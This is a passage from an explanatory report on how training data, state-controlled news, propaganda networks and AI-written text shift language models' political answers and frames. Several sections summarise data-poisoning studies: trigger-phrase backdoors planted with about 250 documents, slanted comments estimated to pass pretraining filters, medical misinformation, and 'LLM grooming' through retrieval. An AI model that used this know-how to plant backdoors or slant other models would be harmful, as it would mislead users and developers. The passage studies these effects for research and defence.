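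The remaining errors mostly exaggerate how different the past was from the present. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become implausibly pious. The prompts also ask for a particular period's view, which is different from the model's default frame. With a good prompt, a modern model can now write a more convincing page in the style of 1910 than Talkie can, but it returns to a modern outlook when the prompt doesn't mention a date.

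## Does state-controlled news in the training data change what models say?

Researchers built the historical models by replacing the whole corpus, but a government can change part of a corpus without access to any model. It influences what its country's newspapers publish, and crawlers collect the articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China. In the paper, "state-coordinated media" means news that a government has scripted or selected, wherever it appears.

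The ideal experiment would train a commercial model twice, with and without state-controlled news. Outsiders can't do that, so the team checked separately whether the news appears in an open corpus, whether commercial models have seen it, and whether training on it changes a model's answers. They then looked for the expected pattern in commercial models, in replies to real users' questions, and in other countries. Each result alone could have another explanation. The studies of models' answers measured favourability, meaning which of two answers reflects better on a country, leader or institution. They did not measure frames, though some of the answers contain one.

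### Scripted news in an open corpus

China's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers to print, and researchers can trace the articles by their shared wording. The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as scripted, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both sets with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl.

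Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3; one judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%. Overall, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was similar for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Under the source formula, these are the pages that matter for a political question.

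Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared some passages with the state text rather than reprinting it. Waight and colleagues think the main reason is that standard official wording spreads across the Chinese web. Blocking the addresses of state outlets, as one developer has done with Russian ones, would therefore leave most of this text in the training data.

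An audit that relies on web addresses will miss most of it too. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another web corpus for pages from known state outlets and found that they made up only 0.2% of its Chinese pages. Text matching found about eight times as much in CulturaX (1.64%), but only 12% of those matches had a known government or news address, which also comes to about 0.2% of the corpus. The two 0.2% figures agree partly by luck, since the two teams used different lists of sites.

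A match doesn't show that a page supports the government, because a critical article that quotes a script at length would also match. How large 1.64% seems also depends on the comparison. It is 41 times the share of documents with a Chinese Wikipedia address, but matching Wikipedia by its text instead lowered the ratio to about 12, perhaps because deduplication had kept copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

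### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the team tested five of the companies' models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, for memorisation. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of the state text and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one, allowing for small differences.

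The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The state phrases were no easier to guess, according to a separate estimate of predictability. The percentages don't measure how much state news the models had seen, because the team chose phrases that recur often.

One of the phrases the models completed lists party slogans, including the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". Because a model can learn such slogans from text other than state articles, the team also tested random three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that the training data included whole state-coordinated articles.

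### Training a model on the scripts

To measure how state-controlled news affects a model's answers, the team continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents each. One copy was trained on scripted news, and another on unscripted articles from the same group of newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX that shared little or no wording with the state text. The team then trained all three copies and the original model to answer questions, using the same set of examples, nearly all in English. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, were more favourable to China than the original's.

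After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training used at most 512 tokens of each article, or 3.3 million tokens in total. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China's socialist system a form of democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy". This last answer uses a different standard for what counts as democratic, which is close to a change of frame, but it is a single example.

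The effect was weaker when the questions were in English. Among other languages, it was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The main results held in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the question-and-answer examples into Chinese reduced the effect somewhat.

One reviewer objected that a commercial model is trained on state news mixed with far more neutral and even hostile text, while this small model was trained on almost nothing else. The team replied by pointing to their two comparison texts and to the large share of state wording in CulturaX's text on sensitive subjects, but they agree that the experiment only demonstrates a plausible mechanism. The new text was also added at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence than it does earlier.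 The topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have said more about national leaders than the unscripted ones did.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from this text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

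However, that 52.8% is an average across questions about other countries. The assistants mostly preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions and the English one on others. A larger test, with language models as judges, helps explain this. The Chinese-prompted answers were often more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well, but showed no consistent pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom. On questions about China, the Chinese-prompted answer was judged more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Correcting the judges' ratings with a sample of human ones barely changed the results.

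Researchers' questions can be more pointed than those of ordinary users, so the team also collected 822 real prompts to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. But half of a sample of Chinese political prompts to ChatGPT were requests to write something, often a school essay or a text for work. Such a request can imply a frame, which makes it a poorer test of a model's default than a plain question.

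*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and uses six models as judges. All nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese. The results leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so the comparison omits many of the questions these two models treated as most sensitive.

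### Other explanations for the gap

People who write in Chinese may simply be more positive about China than people who write in English, even without state influence. The Llama experiment suggests this is part of the explanation, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, so general sentiment can't easily account for all of it. No one has measured how much of the gap in commercial models comes from scripts and how much from sincere opinion. The two are also hard to separate because censors remove criticism from ordinary websites, so a Chinese corpus could favour the government even if it contained no scripted news.

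Translation is a less convincing explanation. If translated Chinese sounded warmer than English, the judges should have preferred it for every country. In the larger test, the judges also saw each pair of answers in both languages, so neither answer was always the translated one. A question's meaning can still change slightly in translation, which is harder to rule out.

The developer's own choices could matter too. An American company has no obvious reason to make its model favour Beijing only when the user writes in Chinese. A developer's preference should appear in every language, as it does with DeepSeek, whose models come from a Chinese company. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only a small gap between languages (the Chinese-prompted answer wins 59% of the time) because its English answers are already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the website, therefore compares models with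 the language held constant, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages. When Alali and colleagues asked models direct questions in English, DeepSeek sided with China on all five Chinese issues in their study, including Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while the other models mostly did not.

Post-training could still affect the size of the gap in American models. If a developer does most of this training in English, the English answers could become more critical while the Chinese ones stay closer to the base model's. The favourable view would then come from the pretraining data, but post-training would have made it less visible in English.

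### Press freedom in 37 countries

In their last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because the media of such a country should supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in both the national language and English. They then compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

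The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable of the two. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The team suggests that competing news outlets attract readers with negative stories. *Cross-National Audit*, the website's version of this study, shows the same relationship.

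English might be a poor baseline if English-language writers are hostile to unfree governments. The team repeated the study with Spanish and then Chinese as the comparison language, and the pattern held except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was Chinese. They also asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. If models were just more positive in certain languages, the same relationship should have appeared in these answers, but it generally did not. Questions about individual leaders produced much smaller differences, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

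The result is a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom may also differ in wealth, in how much text their languages have online, or in how popular their governments really are. Many of these governments also control the media by less direct means than China's scripts. The study supports a link between media control and models' answers, but it doesn't test any particular mechanism.

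### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on one conflict, the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. The ratings measure stance, but some statements come close to frames. For example, one blames the war on NATO's expansion, and its counterpart blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy.

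Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, which gives a score between −100 and +100. The score was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine, but its size varied widely. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

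Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with less pro-Ukrainian scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries), and give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71 across 41 donors). The pattern was similar for all three models.

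State media could contribute to these differences, but Chupilkin did not trace any of them to training text. Public opinion could explain them equally well, since people sympathetic to Russia also write web pages. The score in Russian is also only about three points from the average country's, although Li and colleagues found more non-English pages from Russia's state outlets than from any other country's. A model that understands a language badly may also score near zero because it gives middling ratings to every statement, which would make it look less pro-Ukrainian. That could partly explain the result in Sango, but not the difference between Swedish and Mandarin, which both have plenty of text.

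### Why some text has more influence

Waight and colleagues propose that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and publishes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

Official phrases stay frequent in training data because deduplication removes copies of an article but not a phrase that recurs in thousands of otherwise different pages. Independent journalists who shared an opinion would word it in many ways, so none of their phrases would be as frequent. The state's frame therefore gets the advantage described earlier for stock phrases.

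State outlets also benefit from being free to read, while many newspapers block crawlers. Li and colleagues' dataset, WorldStateMedia, shows the result. They searched two open corpora for the web addresses of known state and public outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. They separated government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. In the English data, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

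Part of that rise came from growth in controlled outlets' pages, which more than doubled in 2016. The jump after mid-2024 happened mainly because independent outlets opted out of crawling. All these outlets together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of the English web data over the period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. These figures use the labels for 2025, when the American government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, moved to the controlled group. With the labels for 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

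State and public outlets are much more prominent in languages with little other text.

| Language | Share of web pages from state and public outlets | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

These outlets publish far more in Russian, but there is so much other Russian text online that their share is 1.0%. The table covers pages on all subjects, so their share of political text is probably higher. It also doesn't show which government's views the pages express, since several governments can publish in the same language.

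Li and colleagues compared how Russian and Ukrainian state media treat Crimea. Russian outlets stress who controls the territory in practice, while Ukrainian outlets stress the internationally recognised border. The researchers did not train models on the dataset, so this is direct evidence about frames in the text rather than in a model. In another experiment, they gave models state media articles to consult while answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the model received, most strongly when the articles were in English for foreign readers. That effect comes from text supplied with the question, so it could add to anything the model had learned in training.

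### Democratic governments and commercial media

Governments in countries with a free press also influence corpora. In the table, public broadcasters in democracies supply about as much of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori as state and public outlets supply in Belarusian or Khmer. These broadcasters are independent, so they are less likely to all follow a government's line, but a model trained on a single broadcaster's output would still tend to learn that broadcaster's choice of subjects and usual frames.

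Waight and colleagues also tested models on childhood vaccine schedules, a topic unrelated to propaganda. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on when children should receive each dose of a vaccine, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for the right age in months. They asked in each country's main language without naming the country. This test measures factual answers, not stance or framing.

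Every model most often gave the age in the American schedule, between 65% and 78% of the time. Some countries recommend the same ages as the United States. Among the 487 recommendations that differ, GPT-4o gave the local age in about 8% of cases when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and in about 17% when 98% did. A health ministry therefore seems to have more influence on answers in a language that few people speak outside its country. Even then, the model usually gave parents an age that their own country does not recommend, which could happen without anyone in the American government intending it.

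An English answer about China draws on commercial newspapers, which have owners, audiences and habits of their own. The favourability tests only rank that answer against the Chinese one, and can't determine which is more accurate or whether both omit something important. Competing newspapers can also settle on one frame without instructions, as Entman's example of the Gulf War shows, but unlike a state, they can't order every other outlet to print the same words or have a rival account deleted. Waight and colleagues think that governments have influenced models mostly by accident so far, but warn that officials who learn of the effect have a reason to plant text on purpose.

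## How much slanted text does it take?

Under the source formula, the effect of planted text depends on its share of what the corpus contains about one topic, not on its share of the whole corpus. The amount someone would need to plant therefore depends on how much other text the corpus contains about that topic.

Suppose a corpus about the size of Olmo 3's has 6 trillion tokens, including 6 billion about a major war and 600,000 about a boundary dispute between two villages. Adding 1,000 slanted articles of 600 tokens each would increase its size by 0.00001%. If the articles were about the war, they would make up 0.01% of the text on that topic and should have no noticeable effect, but if they were about the village dispute, they would make up half of the text on it.

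The 6,400 scripted articles shifted Llama 2's answers about China, but the model was trained on little other Chinese text, so we can't infer what share of an ordinary corpus would have to be slanted to have the same effect.

### A fixed number of documents

The best-known result on this question seems to imply that slanted text's share of the training data doesn't matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into ordinary text. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

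A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

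This is weak evidence about everyday framing, because the trigger is rare. If the phrase appears only in the planted documents, they supply all the text that follows it, however large the corpus is. Planted articles about a war, however, are mixed with ordinary text about it. A corpus twice the size will contain roughly twice as much text about the war, so a fixed number of planted articles will make up about half as large a share of that text.

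Souly and colleagues' models also had to learn only one simple rule. Gu and colleagues' models had to memorise thousands of unrelated facts, which may be why they failed to learn them even when those facts made up a much larger share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues wanted their models to behave normally without the trigger, whereas a default frame needs no trigger. They did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or whether the effect survives realistic post-training.

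Some news coverage has overstated the result. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article about Russian propaganda, presents it as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size.

### Slant without a trigger

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a default. They first simulated how much planted text could get through the filters used for Olmo 3, and estimated that 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. They compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after it. A planted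 comment is also only a few dozen words of a page, so planted text would make up a much smaller share of the tokens.

The team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which a small share of the tokens favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured preference between the companies, not framing, by counting how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

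The table shows the percentage-point change for the smallest and largest models, compared with models of the same size trained without the slanted text. The token counts are approximate, based on the team's ratio of 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Slanted share of tokens | Slanted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
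| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After pretraining, the shift follows the number of slanted tokens more closely than their share of the training data. When slanted text made up 0.001% of the data, the largest model shifted almost four times as far as the smallest, probably because it was trained on twenty times as many slanted tokens. Beyond a few million slanted tokens, adding more made little difference.

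The source formula doesn't predict this. Under the formula, the same share of the corpus should mean the same share of the text about the two companies, and so the same shift. One possible reason is that few web pages answer a question like "Boeing or Airbus?" so directly, so there would be little other text to offset the slanted text, as with a trigger. Neither this experiment nor the one with triggers varied the amount of opposing text, which could matter most for a war or an election.

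Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, removed much of the effect. At the highest rate of slanted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the slanted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, which made it look more like ordinary prose, the two largest models kept almost none of the shift (+0.1 and −0.3 points). The test used 20 questions for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

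*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) also found an effect when 0.001% of a training set was medical misinformation, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the change. The experiment measured harmful medical content, so it is evidence about false claims, not frames.

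### When two accounts compete

Accurate text can lose its advantage over an equal amount of inaccurate text when the errors are consistent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, with the rest spread over all the possible wrong ones. When all the errors in one type of problem followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, and the small shortfall from an even split arose mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

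So the model somewhat favoured the truth over random mistakes, but not over a consistent falsehood. However, the correct solution did have a small advantage over one other false rule, which affected only one step of each calculation. If the pattern carries over to news, a campaign that repeats one story should do better than a collection of contradictory rumours of the same total length. Two frames for the same facts are both consistent, so consistency should give neither an advantage.

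Style can still give one side an advantage. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts contradict each other, models learn faster from formal texts with fewer spelling errors and tend to favour the information in them. This preference was stronger in larger models. These features seem to have this effect when they are typical of text that agrees with the majority. A news agency's articles may therefore have more influence than the same amount of text from an online forum.

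### Found by search or learned in training

Real propaganda campaigns are harder to study, partly because a chatbot can get a claim in two ways. It may have learned the claim in training, in which case the claim can affect answers without any visible source, and removing it may require more training. Or it may get the claim through retrieval, in which the chatbot's software searches the web when a user asks a question and adds the pages it finds to the prompt. Slanting an answer through retrieval takes far less text, because a search returns only a handful of pages, and on an obscure subject a single article could supply all the retrieved text. Blocking that article keeps it out of later searches.

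Most of the debate about real campaigns concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories 33% of the time.

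Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network is deliberately targeting AI. They cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in a talk there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" were more cautious. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they called influencing chatbots the network's "potential intent".

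About six weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Just four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

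The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, but three others concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Developers may also have reacted to NewsGuard's report in the meantime.

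All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from prompts about obscure details, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, and see little evidence of successful grooming. They argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would focus on niche stories, but the Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material of every kind.

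This is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but it matters less for the network's effects. Publishing a large number of articles should have the most influence where nobody else has written anything, whether or not the publishers planned this. The study is also small, and its prompts were all in English.

### Newer tests

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with live search, on claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its 128 answers, but Mistral presented it as true in about a third of all its answers and Claude in about a fifth.

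One question was whether Russia had captured Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so asking each question only once could easily give a misleading result.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of models from five companies (Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). Demos asked questions in English, French and German based on 50 narratives from a sanctioned Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian report on the study, the models rejected the false claims in 52% of answers, and in 16.6% they used the organisation's material in a way that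 could help spread it. OpenAI replied that its tested model had been available only to developers and was no longer in use.

The German broadcaster NDR found less influence. It asked chatbots 30 questions, and they cited the Pravda network in response to only two, according to Centrum.cz. Yet the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

We can't tell from these percentages whether the problem is growing, because each team asked different questions and counted different things. The percentages mostly measure false claims and citations, so they are also weak evidence about default frames. A chatbot could reject every false story about the war and still use the frame that those stories support.

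### What the tests leave open about training

The evidence from these campaigns is mainly about retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots connected to search engines. The claim about Volnoye dates from July 2026, so Claude and Mistral are unlikely to have learned it in training.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim (10 without the block and 13 with it). Unlisted sites may have carried the same claims, or the questions may have suggested them. The model could also have learned some of the claims in training, but the test can't separate these explanations.

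DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) raised the concern that Wikipedia articles citing Pravda sites could pass the network's material on to models. This is plausible because, although a link alone wouldn't add a Pravda article's text to the training data, an editor's summary would add some of its content.

At least one developer has removed the network's pages from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, trained without Pravda sites and other outlets under EU sanctions. The developer also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, including the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights, because Russian law punishes people who publish dissenting views on them. It acknowledges that this may have removed some of the variety in Russian public discussion. It couldn't afford to train a second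 model with these pages left in, and it hasn't tested the finished model for political bias, so the effect of removing them is unknown.

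## What happens when the training text is written by AI?

The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which comes to about 2 billion tokens if they averaged 600 tokens each. One data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of AI-written text for a single language model, Trinity Large. Developers make this synthetic text to improve performance, not to promote a viewpoint, but the generating model's framing habits can still end up in a large part of the corpus.

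### How AI text gets into a corpus

The largest amounts of AI-written training text come from rewriting web pages. A developer picks pages that score well on a quality filter and has a model turn each one into something like a set of questions and answers or a clearer lesson on the same material. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), rewritten web text came to about 6.5 trillion tokens, with another trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token mix, AI text made up over 40% of the total. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia added 2.1 trillion tokens by having Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite web pages using five prompts.

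A model can also write from scratch, given only a topic and perhaps an intended reader. Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbooks and articles, is a well-known open example.

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher, usually its answers and sometimes its probabilities for each next token. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents a "sovereign" model, but the model was trained partly on exercises that Nvidia generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is 4.3% synthetic question-and-answer pairs and nearly 5% synthetic code.

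Other AI text enters training data by accident, because people publish it online and crawlers collect it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share was rising by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

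The correction isn't perfect, since the estimates for 2019, when there was very little AI-written text, still range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on the group of sites. A page that a person wrote and an AI edited also counts the same as one that an AI wrote entirely. These are shares of pages before filtering. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their quality scores, as described earlier, so polished AI text may pass filters more easily than other pages.

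### What rewriting does to a frame

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for ordinary web documents. Some of the missing text is probably clutter, but a model that shortens an account of the clearing of the central square also has to drop some details and order the rest. A rewrite could open with the reopened square, leave the twelve injured people for the last line, and still pass any check for accuracy. It would also preserve a false claim that someone had planted in the original. When one model rewrites the pages of both sides, its habits of wording and emphasis affect them all, so the corpus can lose some of its frames even when the facts are preserved.

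Rewriting also changes source weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting small, high-quality datasets to reduce how often they had to be repeated. Rewriting affects a frame much as upsampling does, because five rewrites of one article are five documents that deduplication is unlikely to recognise as copies.

Rewriting pages with AI may have little effect on the balance between two sides. In the earlier example, a filter kept 1,200 pages with the public-order frame and 600 with the repression frame. Suppose the developer then adds five rewrites of each of the best-scoring pages, 200 from the first group and 75 from the second. The public-order frame's share rises from 67% to 69%. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests whether rewriting can make noisy, low-quality pages useful. If it can, rewriting could instead return participants'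 accounts that a filter would have discarded to the corpus, though in the generator's words.

When synthetic text isn't based on a source page, whoever writes the prompts chooses its subjects. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic collections on law, factual recall and moral scenarios. Adding the legal collection to a smaller model's pretraining raised the model's average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7, so developers have good reason to generate such text. Some also generate text about how AI systems behave. But the prompt defines the problem the text addresses. For example, asking for a lesson on keeping order at protests defines a different problem from asking for one on limits to the right of assembly. On a subject with little human-written text, a few thousand such lessons could supply most of what a model learns about it.

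### Grokipedia

Grokipedia lets researchers compare an AI-written reference work with a human-written one, article by article. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles by its model Grok, presenting it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. A few months earlier, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Outsiders can't check how much of this xAI has done, because it doesn't publish Grok's training corpus.

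*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) gives an example of how Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ. Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a bill in 2019 that banned abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia reports the same event but begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which presents the signing as an act of conviction. The added phrase raised a classifier's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1. That seems excessive, since many readers would take the phrase as plain description.

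Koch and Posztos used this classifier on biographies of American politicians. They measured a biography's lean as the average probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives, minus the average probability that the author supports liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average, while Democrats' biographies differed little on average. Among politicians who had served in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had more right-leaning biographies on both sites, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the political differences between biographies and doesn't favour a party.

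Their own estimates also show a shift to the right. On a scale where liberal voting records score below zero and conservative ones above, a politician at zero moves right by 0.067, and only those below about −0.3 move left.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) asked four models to rate articles about 1,394 government members from around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. The ratings measure favourability, not framing. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 30% of Wikipedia's, and all four, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. It was less favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, while Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to them. Claude rated 25% of all articles neutral and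 DeepSeek rated 87% neutral, and the study did not compare the models' ratings with human ones.

The two audits suggest different causes. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This should make biographies of left-wing and right-wing politicians equally flattering, but the judges in the other audit found the right-wing ones more flattering. The difference could come from the choice of politicians or from what each audit measured, since an author's apparent politics is not the same as the author's attitude to the subject.

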